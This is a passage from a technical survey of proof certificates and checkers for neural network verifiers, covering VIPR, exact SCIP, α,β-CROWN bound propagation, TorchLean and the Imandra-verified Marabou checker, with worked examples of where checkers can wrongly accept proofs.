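Solvers also add cuts, which are inequalities that exclude fractional solutions but keep every whole-number one. VIPR needs no extra rule for many cuts, because the certificate can derive each one separately under two assumptions, such as $x_1\le 0$ and $x_1\ge 1$, and then unsplit.

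For a ReLU network written as a MILP, splitting on a ReLU means assuming that its binary variable $a$ satisfies $a\le 0$ in one case and $a\ge 1$ in the other, which VIPR can express directly. Input splits are harder because VIPR allows unsplitting only on expressions that must be whole numbers. To split an input $x\in[0,1]$ at 0.5, one could add a variable $t$ that is 0 or 1, with $\frac12t\le x\le\frac12+\frac12t$. This excludes no input, but it changes the problem, and that change needs justification.

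*A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) points out that VIPR verifies only the integer program written in the certificate, which may differ from the intended one. For a network, that program includes the bounds $l$ and $u$ for every undecided ReLU, so a certificate with wrong bounds could pass even an exact checker.

### Checkers and solvers for VIPR

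The original checker, viprchk, is a C++ program that calculates with exact fractions. In the first experiments, a version of the solver SCIP that wrote certificates took 48.0 seconds on average for 39 easy problems, while the ordinary exact version took 23.2. The difference arose partly because logging supported fewer of the solver's methods. Checking took 11.5 seconds. A companion program that removes unnecessary steps cut the average certificate file from 77 to 34 MB, and one extreme case from 10 GB to 8 kB.

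Simple rules did not guarantee a correct checker. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, Wood, Zhou and colleagues (2023) forged a certificate for the problem of maximising $x_1+x_2$ when both variables are 0 or 1. The maximum is 2, but the certificate gave it as 1, and the checker viprchk accepted it. The forged proof used the solution $(0,1)$ to justify $x_1+x_2\le 1$, although that solution shows only that the maximum is at least 1. Wood and colleagues then defined precisely when a certificate is valid and built a checker that translates it into a formula for the SMT solver cvc5. They verified the logic of this translation with the program verification tool Why3. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* also mentions a checker verified in the proof assistant HOL4 and available through CakeML.

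SCIP 10.0, released in November 2025, is the first version of the solver in which users can turn on exact solving, and it can write VIPR certificates. Of 350 benchmark runs that at least one setting solved within two hours, the exact mode solved 161 and the default floating-point mode solved 342. The exact mode was about ten times slower than the default, and three to four times slower than a floating-point version limited to the same features.

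The certificates also start only after presolving, the step that simplifies the problem, so they omit the same kind of step as Marabou's proofs do. A separate method can certify presolving when every variable is 0 or 1, but a network's inputs and neurons are real numbers. According to SCIP's documentation, the certificate files are also incomplete when the solver generates cuts, which it does by default.

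Even when every leaf has a certificate, the claim that the leaves cover the whole problem can still have to be taken on trust. Looney, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory*, used exact SCIP to prove a case of Chvátal's conjecture, which concerns families of sets. An earlier run had solved the same case in 5.2 days without a certificate, which would have exceeded a terabyte. Looney and colleagues divided the problem into smaller ones, whose VIPR certificates passed the checker. These certificates do not show that the smaller problems together cover the original one, which depends on a written proof about the method and on the program that divided the problem.

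### Could Gurobi supply such a certificate?

One proof format cannot serve many branch-and-bound verifiers at present. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* notes that most solvers do not make their search trees or cuts readily available, and SCIP's developers say that floating-point solvers cannot produce certificates that others can verify. Rounding alone would not prevent certification, because a program can often repair rounded multipliers, but the solver must first return them. Solvers can do this for linear programs, so a verifier that splits until every ReLU has a fixed phase could get a Farkas vector from Gurobi at each leaf and repair it if necessary. A verifier that passes Gurobi a leaf with undecided ReLUs gets only the answer "infeasible".

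One way round this would be to keep the fast verifier for the search and use exact SCIP for the leaves. The verifier would write an APTP tree, SCIP would produce a VIPR proof for each leaf, and unsplit steps would join them into one certificate. For α,β-CROWN's proofs, SCIP would have to solve an average of about 230 integer programs per proof exactly, each typically with a few hundred binary variables. The user would also have to turn off presolving or trust it.

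## Can verifiers that run on GPUs produce proofs?

In principle, they can. A GPU verifier computes each bound by adding up linear inequalities, and the coefficients it uses prove the bound. It could save those coefficients whenever it closes a branch, and a checker could then repeat the sums in exact arithmetic. Existing tools do only parts of this. TorchLean, a project in the proof assistant Lean, recomputes some of these bounds but accepts others without checking them. A new verifier called ny writes exact certificates, but only for certain networks.

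### Why the fastest verifiers leave no proof behind

Marabou gets its proofs from the simplex tableau, whose rows record how it combined the query's equations. α,β-CROWN has no tableau because on most problems it passes linear bounds backwards through the network instead of solving a linear program. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, compare this backward pass to computing a gradient, which takes about as long. The GPU can process tens of thousands of branches at once, and the verifier drops each one as soon as its bound rules out a violation. When the verifier returns UNSAT, it therefore has no record of the reasons for that answer.

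Floating-point arithmetic is a further obstacle. α,β-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, according to Ladner and colleagues. Its results depend on rounding and the order of addition, so a checker may not reproduce its bounds exactly.

The verifier also tunes its coefficients by gradient ascent, which improves a bound through many small adjustments. A certificate can leave out this search because only the final coefficients matter for the proof.

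### Two lines around a ReLU

Suppose a ReLU has input $z$ and output $v$, and $z$ ranges over $[l,u]$ with $l<0<u$. Bound propagation encloses the output between two lines:

$$\alpha z\;\le\; v\;\le\;\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph, and the graph never rises above this line. The lower line is valid for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, because $\alpha z$ is at most $z$ when $z$ is positive and at most 0 when $z$ is negative. The verifier replaces both lines with $v=z$ if the ReLU is always active, or with $v=0$ if it is always inactive.

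To bound the network's output from above, the verifier writes it as a weighted sum of the last ReLUs' outputs. It replaces each ReLU's output with its upper line if the weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. The result is an expression in the ReLUs' inputs, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. The verifier repeats the replacement layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. It then sets each input to its upper or lower bound, depending on the sign of its coefficient, as the checker does for a Farkas vector. CROWN works this way and chooses the lines' slopes by a fixed rule, while α-CROWN searches for better slopes.

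Case splits bring in a second kind of coefficient. For example, take a ReLU with input $z=x_1+x_2$, where both inputs lie between $-1$ and 1, and suppose a branch has fixed it as inactive, so $z\le 0$. If bound propagation gives $y\le x_1+x_2$, the largest value over the whole square is 2, at $x_1=x_2=1$. That point is not in the branch, but the split cuts the square along a diagonal, so no pair of input bounds can express it. The verifier can use the split by adding $-\beta z$ to the right side, where $\beta\ge 0$. Since $z\le 0$ in this branch, the added term is never negative, and the bound remains valid:

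$$y\le (1-\beta)(x_1+x_2).$$

With $\beta=1$, this gives $y\le 0$. The multiplier $\beta$ gives β-CROWN its name.

By weak duality, every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and every $\beta\ge 0$ gives a valid bound if $l$ and $u$ are correct. A bad choice only weakens the bound, so the verifier can search in low precision, in any order and on any hardware. The checker then confirms that the coefficients are within their limits and makes one backward pass with exact fractions. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) classifies verifiers by the evidence they construct, and describes α,β-CROWN as using a dual certificate at each node of its search. Exporting these certificates requires no new kind of reasoning because they already exist during the run.

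### A query that needs one split

Consider the network

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x),\qquad -1\le x\le 1.$$

Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the output $y$ is always 0. If a violation means $y\ge\frac14$, the query is UNSAT. Interval arithmetic gives only $y\le 1$, because it treats the two terms as independent, though both depend on the same $x$.

Call the two ReLU outputs $v_1$ and $v_2$. The upper line for the first is $v_1\le\frac12(x+1)$, and the lower line for the second is $v_2\ge 2\alpha x$. Together they give

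$$y\le\tfrac12(x+1)-\alpha x=\tfrac12+\left(\tfrac12-\alpha\right)x.$$

The largest value of the right side is $\frac12+|\frac12-\alpha|$. The best slope is therefore $\alpha=\frac12$, and the best bound is $\frac12$, which does not exclude a violation. More tuning would not help, so the verifier has to split on the sign of $x$:

| Branch | First ReLU | Bound on $y$ | Best $\alpha$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
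| $x\ge 0$ | $v_1=x$ | $(1-\alpha)x$ | 1 | $y\le 0$ |
| $x\le 0$ | $v_1=0$ | $-\alpha x$ | 0 | $y\le 0$ |

With these slopes, $x$ disappears from both bounds, so $\beta$ can be 0. The certificate needs only the split and the coefficients for each branch. If the GPU had stopped at $\alpha=0.999999$ in the first branch, the exact bound would be 0.000001 instead of 0, which is still far below $\frac14$.

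These coefficients are Farkas-style multipliers in another form. The lower line $v\ge\alpha z$ is a mixture of two constraints, $v\ge z$ with weight $\alpha$ and $v\ge 0$ with weight $1-\alpha$. For the bound of $\frac12$ before the split, the combination is:

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| $v_1-\frac12x\le\frac12$ | $1$ |
| $2x-v_2\le 0$ | $\frac14$ |
| $-v_2\le 0$ | $\frac14$ |

Adding these up gives $v_1-\frac12v_2\le\frac12$, so CheckEntail, the checker for entailed inequalities described earlier, would accept the multipliers unchanged. A short program could translate a GPU verifier's coefficients into the formats that exact checkers already read.

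### Bounds inside the network need proofs too

The upper line depends on $l$ and $u$, so a wrong range can lead to a false proof, as it can in APTPchecker's integer programs. The checker must therefore either derive the range of every undecided ReLU itself or find a proof of that range in the certificate.

Li and colleagues explain that the simplest way to get tight ranges is to treat each neuron as if it were the output and run the same backward pass for it. Each of these passes can have its own slopes, and α,β-CROWN tunes them together with the slopes for the final bound. If it exported only the slopes for the final bound, the checker would have to use wider ranges, and a correct proof might fail.

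The ranges can also change during the search. In the example, the branch $x\ge 0$ puts $2x$ in $[0,2]$, so the second ReLU is active as well. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify for the 2025 competition. This method tightens ranges inside the network during branch and bound and removes parts of branches that contain no violation. A certificate would need evidence for every tightened range and every part removed.

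APTP already records α,β-CROWN's splits on neurons and has a test that they cover every case. If it also recorded each leaf's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ values, including those for the ranges inside the network, an exact checker could close the leaves without Gurobi.

### What TorchLean recomputes

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, present a framework for defining, running and verifying neural networks in Lean. Two of the authors, Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang, also lead the α,β-CROWN team. TorchLean has three kinds of tools for bound propagation, which differ in how much they check:

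| Tool | Recomputes the bound? | Checks that branches cover the region? | Comparison with exported numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound passes in Lean | Yes | Not applicable, since they do not split | None |
| Per-node checkers | Yes, using ranges from the file | No | Must match within a tolerance |
| α,β-CROWN leaf checker | No | No | Reads them as given |

The bound passes compute everything from the network's weights and the input region. TorchLean's *Verification* describes a theorem that, for a list of supported layers, the interval bounds contain every value the network can produce. The theorem assumes that the arithmetic is correct. A similar theorem for the passes with linear bounds also assumes that the rule for each layer is valid. TorchLean has separate proofs of these rules for α-CROWN and for its version of α,β-CROWN.

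George and colleagues tried the passes on 30 queries about MNIST classifiers. Interval bounds proved none, and linear bounds proved 6 with or without tuned slopes. The version with tuned slopes took 14.21 seconds. An α-CROWN program on an A100 GPU proved 13 in 7.67 seconds, but George and colleagues do not count its results as checked until Lean has replayed the exported coefficients. The six results from Lean also have a gap, because the Lean program used ordinary floating-point numbers, which Lean's logic cannot reason about.

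TorchLean also includes a model of 32-bit arithmetic that can be used in Lean proofs, but calculating with it is slow. One step in the design of a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds with this model.

### The per-node checkers

For each step of the network's calculation, a per-node certificate lists a range, a pair of linear bounds and, where needed, the slopes. TorchLean's *CROWNNodeCertAlphaBeta* describes a checker that goes through these steps in order. It reads the previous step's bounds from the certificate, recomputes the next ones using the network's weights, and compares them with those in the certificate.

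In this format, "beta" is a flag that marks a ReLU as inactive ($-1$), undecided (0) or active (1), rather than the multiplier $\beta$. The checker accepts "active" only if the range in the file has no negative values, and then uses the exact rule $v=z$. It accepts "inactive" only if the range has no positive values, and then uses $v=0$. However, TorchLean's *α/β-CROWN certificate step function (graph dialect)* notes that the theorem behind this step assumes the ranges are correct. If the file states a range of $[0.3,2]$ for a neuron that can reach $-1$, the checker accepts "active" and the resulting bound may be false. A separate checker for interval bounds could catch this, provided the user runs it on the same ranges.

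The flags work well when the verifier has split the input region. In the example, one certificate could cover $[0,1]$, where both ReLUs are active, and another could cover $[-1,0]$, where both are inactive. Each would give $y=0$. The user would still have to check that the two intervals cover the whole region, because a per-node certificate covers one region and doesn't list the branches.

Splits on hidden neurons are harder. In the earlier example with $z=x_1+x_2$, the range of $z$ over the square is $[-2,2]$, so the checker would reject the flag "inactive". If the file gave the range as $[-2,0]$ because of the split, the checker would accept the flag, but the bound would stay at 2 instead of falling to 0 because the format has no field for the multiplier $\beta$. A checker for the splits that β-CROWN was designed to handle would therefore need to accept the real multipliers.

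The comparison of bounds also has a weakness, because small errors that the checker accepts can grow from one layer to the next. The checker calculates in floating point and accepts a bound from the file if it matches the checker's own result "up to a small float tolerance". The tolerance is needed because writing numbers as decimals can change their last digits. But each step starts from the bounds in the file, so an error accepted at one step carries over into the next. Suppose the tolerance were $10^{-6}$ and the file gave an upper bound that was too low by that amount. If the next layer multiplied the value by 1,000, that layer's bound would be too low by 0.001 but would still match the recomputed value exactly. The final bound could then be wrong by much more than the tolerance, especially if an attacker chose the weights.

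The theorem is about real numbers, so it does not cover such errors. TorchLean's *End-to-end CROWN certificate-checking framework (graph dialect)* leaves the connection to floating-point runs to a separate theorem. A checker could avoid the problem by carrying forward its own bounds, either exact or rounded outwards, and taking only the slopes and splits from the file. It would then need no tolerance, because it would not compare its bounds with the file's.

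### The leaf checker

The α,β-CROWN leaf checker does much less than its name suggests. TorchLean's *Verification Certificates* describes its input as a file containing a root box and a list of smaller boxes, called leaves, one for each closed branch. The file also gives the lower bounds that α,β-CROWN computed for each leaf and their thresholds. The checker confirms that each leaf lies inside the root box and has at least one bound above its threshold, and that the file is consistent.

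The checker does not run bound propagation, so it would not catch a wrong lower bound written by a verifier with a bug. The documentation states this limit and describes α,β-CROWN as trusted to compute the bounds.

The listed checks also do not test whether the leaves cover the root box. In the example, a file with the root box $[-1,1]$ and the leaves $[-1,-0.1]$ and $[0.1,1]$ would pass, although no leaf contains the inputs between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. The checks would also miss a lost leaf at the edge, because the current exporter computes the root box from the leaves. If it lost the leaf $[0,1]$, it would write $[-1,0]$ as the root box, and the file would still be consistent. The user would have to notice that the root box no longer matches the query.

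TorchLean's *AbCrown Leaf Certificate* suggests using the checker to test that files export and import correctly, and the checker is suitable for that. It can also catch a leaf that the verifier marked as closed without a sufficient bound.

These descriptions may already be out of date, since Reservoir (2026), Lean's package index, lists further releases of TorchLean up to August 2026. A newer TorchLean overview, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, describes an added library that can prove limits on rounding errors, which could help connect the theorems to actual runs. The overview still states that an accepted certificate is a guarantee only together with the checker's soundness theorem and that theorem's assumptions. A full Lean proof also requires Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, to confirm evidence that the certificate was accepted.

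### Exact certificates from ny

The certificates of alabsystems' *ny*, a verifier created by Andrew Yates, are closer to the scheme above. They contain exact fractions, so a checker needs no tolerance. These details come from the developer's own documentation. The software is at an early stage and did not take part in VNN-COMP 2026.

According to that documentation, ny implements CROWN, α-CROWN and β-CROWN with branch and bound, and can run on GPUs. It searches in floating point while tracking the rounding error. When it has proved a property of a fully connected ReLU network with up to 8,192 hidden neurons, it can rederive the CROWN bound in exact arithmetic. It checks the multipliers and the inequalities they combine, then writes them to a file as a certificate. Clean, a separate checker released alongside ny, can then replay the certificate.

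The documentation's example is a network that computes $|x|$ for $x$ between $-1$ and 1, and the claim is that its output stays below 2. Since $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the two upper lines are $\frac12(x+1)$ and $\frac12(1-x)$. They sum to 1, which proves the claim without a split. The documentation gives no example of a certificate with several branches and does not specify whether the format supports more than one branch. If it doesn't, ny could not certify the query that needs one split, even though its search could solve it.

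ny also switches certificates off in competition mode so that it can prove more properties in the time available. Its competition-style results therefore do not show how many answers it could certify.

For the SAT ReLU benchmark, whose networks encode logical formulas, ny uses a different kind of proof, called LRAT. Its developer reports that a checker in Lean replayed these proofs for all 50 UNSAT queries. The proofs show that the networks have no violating inputs only if the formulas represent the networks correctly.

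The documentation also describes safety proofs for five of the nine control systems in the CERSYVE benchmark. For each one, ny first shows that the system remains safe for one step, and a theorem checked by a proof assistant's kernel extends this to any number of steps. The theorem assumes ny's one-step answers, so those answers need their own certificates.

### Cutting planes

α,β-CROWN tightens its bounds further with cutting planes, using methods called GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. A cutting plane is a linear inequality that holds for every run of the network but does not follow from the lines around its ReLUs. The example supplies one, $v_1\le\frac12v_2$. At $x=0$, the lines allow $v_1=\frac12$ and $v_2=0$, which no real run produces. Adding the inequality excludes this point and gives $y\le 0$ without a split.

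In the bound calculation, a cutting plane gets a nonnegative multiplier, just as a split does, and weak duality still applies. The certificate must also prove that the inequality is true. Here the two-branch table above is the proof, and the verifier could store it once and refer to it wherever it uses the inequality.

Gokavarapu proposes a rule for this called Merge. Much like VIPR's unsplit step, it turns the branches' certificates for a bound into a lemma for the undivided problem. A verifier may reuse a lemma in other branches only if the lemma holds for the whole input region. Otherwise, an inequality that is true for $x\ge 0$ could be used in a proof about negative $x$.

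Learned clauses can also become cutting planes. For example, if two ReLUs are never both active, the binary variables for their phases satisfy $a_1+a_2\le 1$, and the clause's Farkas vector proves this inequality. This design has not been implemented yet, and TorchLean's per-node format has no field for cutting planes. α,β-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks, and a certificate would then need a proof from the mixed-integer solver.

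### Layers other than ReLU

α,β-CROWN supports many other operations, and some of them are no harder to certify than a ReLU. Transformers, for example, multiply pairs of variables. If $p\ge l_p$ and $q\ge l_q$, then $(p-l_p)(q-l_q)$ cannot be negative. Multiplying out gives a linear lower bound on the product:

$$pq\ge l_q\,p+l_p\,q-l_p\,l_q.$$

The other three bounds that Li and colleagues list for a product follow in the same way. A checker can recompute all four with exact fractions, and a certificate can mix them as $\alpha$ mixes the two lower bounds for a ReLU.

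Functions such as the exponential, tanh and the sigmoid are harder because their values are usually irrational. A certificate can still use lines with rational coefficients, but it must include a proof that each line stays on the correct side of the curve. For example, the line $1+z$ is a lower bound on $e^z$ for every $z$. But a verifier needs lines fitted to each neuron's range. The floating-point standard also does not fix the results of these functions, so two computers may compute different values for the same input.

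TorchLean's theorem for linear bounds therefore assumes that these lines are correct. Its checker for α-CROWN certificates recomputes them, but *CROWNNodeCert* does not guarantee that the underlying mathematics library is correct. If the verifier and the checker used the same library, an error in the library's tanh function could go unnoticed. TorchLean can instead get ranges for these functions from Arb, a library that computes intervals guaranteed to contain the true value, but Arb then becomes part of the trusted base.

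## Who checks the checker?

A proof assistant can check the checker. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a checker for Marabou's certificates in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in proof assistant, and proved that it never accepts a certificate for a query that has a solution. The checker uses exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors. But checking takes more than four times as long as solving, and the proof does not yet cover a type of step that Marabou needs for larger networks. Users still have to trust Imandra, the code that reads the files, the compiler and the computer.

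### Why Marabou's own checker is not enough

Isac and colleagues proposed to trust Marabou's original checker because it is much simpler than the verifier. But the checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, so it can make the kind of error it is supposed to catch. At a leaf, the checker adds up terms and accepts the leaf if the sum is negative. Suppose the terms are $2^{53}$, 1, 1, $-2^{53}$ and $-1$. The exact sum is 1, so the checker should reject the leaf. In double precision, adding the terms in this order rounds away both 1s, so the checker gets $-1$ and accepts. Ordinary leaves rarely contain such extreme numbers, but somebody could design a network that produces them.

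The checker also isn't fully independent of the verifier. Wu and colleagues describe the checker as a class inside Marabou that runs when the search ends with UNSAT. If a bug in shared code stored a weight incorrectly, the verifier and the checker would both use the wrong network.

A second program that checks the checker would itself need to be checked. Desmartin and colleagues illustrated this in a conference talk with a "re-checker" followed by dots for all the programs that would have to come after it. A soundness proof removes the need for further checkers because it covers every possible certificate.

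### How the Imandra checker works

Imandra programs are written in a subset of the programming language OCaml, and users can prove theorems about these programs in Imandra. The soundness theorem therefore applies to the checker's code rather than to a separate mathematical model that might differ from it.

As in Marabou's own format, a certificate is a tree with a Farkas vector at each leaf. There are two kinds of split:

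- A ReLU split names the ReLU's input $b$, its output $f$ and the auxiliary variable $a=f-b$. One child gets the bounds $b\le 0$ and $f=0$, and the other gets $b\ge 0$ and $a=0$.
- A single-variable split names a variable $x$ and a number $k$. One child gets $x\le k$ and the other gets $x\ge k$.

The data type gives every split exactly two children, so a certificate cannot leave out a case. The vectors can still be wrong, so the checker tests them with a function that calls itself on smaller and smaller trees. At an inner node, the function confirms that a ReLU split belongs to a ReLU in the query, computes the bounds for both children, and then checks both subtrees. At a leaf, it tests the Farkas vector.

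With auxiliary variables, the toy query from the first section needs only one split, on the second ReLU:

| Case | New bounds | Farkas vector | Combined equation | Largest value of the left side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | $b_2\le 0$, $f_2=0$ | $(0,0,1,0,0)$ | $f_2-y=0$ | $-0.25$ |
| Active | $b_2\ge 0$, $a_2=0$ | $(-2,1,0,2,0)$ | $-2x_1+2x_2-b_2-2a_1=0$ | $-2$ |

Both values are negative, so the checker accepts.

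### Why a leaf that passes has no solution

The soundness theorem is that if the checker accepts a tree, no values satisfy all the query's equations, bounds and ReLU constraints. The theorem's proof starts with the tree's leaves.

Desmartin and colleagues use a form of Farkas' lemma about linear polynomials, which are sums of multiples of variables plus a constant. Each equation becomes a polynomial that must equal 0, and each bound becomes one that must be at least 0. For example, $x_1\ge 2$ becomes $x_1-2\ge 0$. The checker adds multiples of the equations to nonnegative multiples of the bounds. At a solution, this sum would have to be at least 0, so if everything cancels except a negative constant, there is no solution. For the active case of the toy query, the sum is the same as in the PICID example, and it leaves $-2$.

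The checker uses Marabou's vector to work out the multipliers for the bounds. A mistake in this step could not make the checker accept an invalid proof, because it then tests whether the variables cancel.

The Imandra proof of the lemma follows the same argument and, with its supporting lemmas, is nearly 200 lines long. Another theorem connects the polynomials to the matrix and lists of bounds in the query. This was difficult because the program looks up a bound by its position in a list, while the proof works through the list one element at a time.

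Other researchers had already proved versions of Farkas' lemma in Isabelle, Coq (now Rocq) and ACL2. Some of the Coq proofs use the original matrix form and depend on a large matrix library, which is one reason Desmartin and colleagues chose polynomials. They proved only the easy half of the lemma.

### Why a split loses no solutions

For a single-variable split, every number is at most $k$ or at least $k$, so every solution of the parent belongs to at least one child. For a ReLU split, take any solution of the parent. It satisfies $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ and $a=f-b$, and there are two possibilities:

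- If $b<0$, then $f=0$, so the solution meets the new bounds of the inactive case.
- If $b\ge 0$, then $f=b$ and $a=0$, so the solution meets the new bounds of the active case.

All other bounds stay the same, so the solution belongs to one of the children.

In the active case, the published statement of this lemma mistakenly sets the upper bound of $b$, rather than the lower bound, to 0. This would exclude a solution with $b=1$. The written proof and the code use the correct bounds. Readers can easily miss such a slip, but Imandra could not have proved the lemma as published.

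Induction extends the result to the whole tree. If a tree passes, both of its child subtrees also pass, so by the induction hypothesis neither child has a solution. Any solution of the parent would also be a solution of one of the children, so the parent has none either. Imandra derived the form of the induction from the checking function's recursive calls, but the researchers still had to supply lemmas, for example that lists keep the right length after a split.

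### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the rows of the matrix, the lists of bounds and the list of variables all have matching lengths, and that every ReLU split refers to a ReLU in the query. Lengths matter because a list that is too short can make the checker accept a bad proof. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) prints the function that computed a leaf's maximum in the first version of the checker. If one list was too short, the function returned the sum so far. Suppose the combined equation is $-x_1+3x_2=0$, with $x_1\ge 2$ and $x_2\le 1$. The left side can be as large as 1, so there is no contradiction. But if the bounds for $x_2$ were missing, the function would return $-2$ and the checker would accept the leaf.

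In the 2025 version, the theorem is about a function called `valid_proof`, which runs structural checks as well as the tree check. A user who ran only the tree check would not have the theorem's guarantee.

### How slow is it?

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two sets of queries, one about predicting collisions between vehicles and one about a robot's navigation. Marabou wrote certificates for 293 and 213 of these queries, and the researchers used the ones smaller than 5 MB:

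| | Collision avoidance | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates checked | 276 | 180 |
| Average time to solve (s) | 5.40 | 5.62 |
| Average time, C++ checker (s) | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Average time, Imandra checker (s) | 24.64 | 26.72 |
| Imandra checker compared with solving | 4.6 times | 4.8 times |
| Imandra checker compared with C++ checker | about 8,000 times | about 900 times |

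Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates, so the test revealed no errors in the C++ checker. Solving and then checking in Imandra takes 5.6 to 5.8 times as long as solving alone.

Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness mainly to exact arithmetic and to the use of lists, which are convenient for proofs but slow for calculations. To read the 500th number in a list, the program has to step through the 499 before it. Most entries in a network's equations are zero, so a structure that stores only the nonzero ones could save a lot of time. The researchers leave a detailed analysis to future work.

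Results from the 2023 version suggest that the lists may slow the checker more than the exact arithmetic does. On five ACAS Xu proofs, the exact checker with lists took about 150 times as long as the C++ checker. A variant that kept the exact arithmetic but stored only nonzero entries took 2 to 3 times as long as the C++ checker on four of the proofs, and 20 times as long on the fifth. This comparison favours the variant, because it accepted all lemmas without checking them and the C++ checker did not. Changing the data structure alone will not make the checker fast, because the variant became slower than the version with lists when it also had to check the lemmas, taking up to 3.4 hours for one proof.

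The two networks in the 2025 test give similar ratios. The researchers suggest that checking time may be proportional to solving time for networks of any size, but two small networks are too few to tell.

### The missing lemmas

The most important gap is that the theorem does not cover lemmas, which are bounds that Marabou derives from the shape of the ReLU rather than from an equation. Desmartin and colleagues turned lemmas off in Marabou for the test, though they describe them as key to scaling to larger queries. The results therefore do not show whether the checker could handle the proofs Marabou writes with lemmas turned on.

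The one-lemma proof of the toy query starts from the bound $b_2\le 0$. To prove this bound with Farkas' lemma, one assumes the opposite, $b_2>0$, and adds

$$\underbrace{(-b_2-2f_1)}_{=\,0}+\underbrace{b_2}_{>\,0}+2\underbrace{f_1}_{\ge\,0}=0.$$

The left side would have to be positive, which is a contradiction. The 2025 checking function ignores lemmas, so if a certificate relied on this one, the function would find no contradiction at the leaf and would reject the certificate, which is inconvenient but safe.

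The researchers had already done part of the work needed to support lemmas. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, extended Farkas' lemma to strict inequalities like $b_2>0$. They also proved all eight of Marabou's ReLU rules, which Imandra managed automatically. One of these rules, for example, derives $a\le 3$ from $b\ge -3$. Yet the 2025 paper still lists the soundness of lemmas as future work. The likely explanation is that the 2024 proofs cover each rule separately, but not the code that applies the rules throughout a tree. The table shows how the project developed:

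| Version | Proved in Imandra | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Basic facts of linear algebra | Leaves, splits and lemmas |
| 2024 | Leaves, ReLU splits and the eight ReLU rules, each separately | A theorem about whole trees |
| 2025 | Whole trees, including single-variable splits | Lemmas within a tree |

The 2025 version also simplified the certificate. The 2024 certificate contained the bounds for every child, and the checker compared them with the split, whereas the newer checker computes the bounds itself.

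The proof that extends the theorem to lemmas should resemble the one for splits. A lemma is safe if every solution at a node also satisfies the new bound, just as a split is safe if every solution belongs to a child. But lemmas will add to the running time, and checking them took about four fifths of the total in the 2023 tests with lists. Marabou's newer tool, PICID, writes a list of clauses instead of a tree, so the Imandra checker would also need a new format and a new proof to handle its output.

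### What users still have to trust

The proof of the checker depends on Imandra, whose automation combines simplification, rewriting and induction. An error in that automation could lead Imandra to accept a false theorem. Somebody also has to check the definitions in the theorem. If "unsatisfiable" were mistakenly defined so that it applied to every query, the theorem would be easy to prove but would not show that the checker is correct.

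The checker also needs code to read its input, which in the 2023 version was a JSON file written by Marabou. If this code misreads the query, the checker could accept a correct proof about a different problem. Misreading the proof tree is harmless because the theorem holds for any tree.

Users can make the checker run faster by translating it from Imandra into ordinary OCaml code and compiling it with a standard compiler. They must then trust the translator, the compiler and the exact arithmetic library, Zarith, along with the operating system and the processor. Users of cake_lpr, a checker for SAT solvers, don't have to trust the compiler because the checker's correctness proof extends to the machine code.

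Another way to avoid this is to let the proof assistant's kernel do the checking. *Improved bounds for universal convex covers of unit arcs* (2026), a geometry paper, does this. Its search programs may use floating-point numbers, but they produce certificates made of fractions. Lean's kernel then confirms that each certificate passes and that passing implies the result. There is no separately compiled checker, so the user mainly has to trust the kernel. However, the proofs of the paper's two bounds required 24,287 and 1,636 automatically generated Lean files. A neural network proof with thousands of leaves might need a similarly large number.

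### Work in other proof assistants

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) calls the Imandra program the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. No equivalent for complete verifiers seems to have appeared yet in Lean, Rocq, Isabelle or CakeML. TorchLean has soundness theorems in Lean for bound propagation, but it does not check the bounds that α,β-CROWN reports for its branches.

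Proof assistants already use verifiers' answers without checking them. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, connect verifiers to Agda, Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra through a specification language called Vehicle. One of their examples is a car that a neural network steers in a crosswind. The proof that the car never leaves the road requires a fact about the network. If its two sensor readings $x_0$ and $x_1$ lie between $-3.25$ and $3.25$, its output $y$ must satisfy

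$$|y+2x_0-x_1|<1.25.$$

A verifier establishes this fact, and the Rocq file states it as an axiom. If the verifier were wrong, Rocq would still accept the proof about the car, but the proof would not apply to the real controller. The same is true of the Imandra version, even though a verified checker exists in that language. Daggitt and colleagues expect that a checked certificate could replace the assumption in future, and describe how this would work in Isabelle.

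The verified VIPR checker in HOL4 might already be usable for some queries. It could in principle confirm an UNSAT answer from exact SCIP, but the user would still have to trust that the integer program represents the network correctly.

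## How large are certificates, and what does checking cost?

For a network with 300 ReLUs, a certificate that justifies every step might take up from about ten megabytes to more than a gigabyte. Checking can take anywhere from a few percent of the solving time to many times the solving time, depending largely on how much the verifier recorded. In 2025 and 2026, researchers produced and checked certificates for networks with up to about 4,000 neurons, while verifiers that don't produce certificates can handle networks with millions of neurons.

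### What determines the size

In Marabou's format, every leaf and every lemma has one vector of multipliers, so

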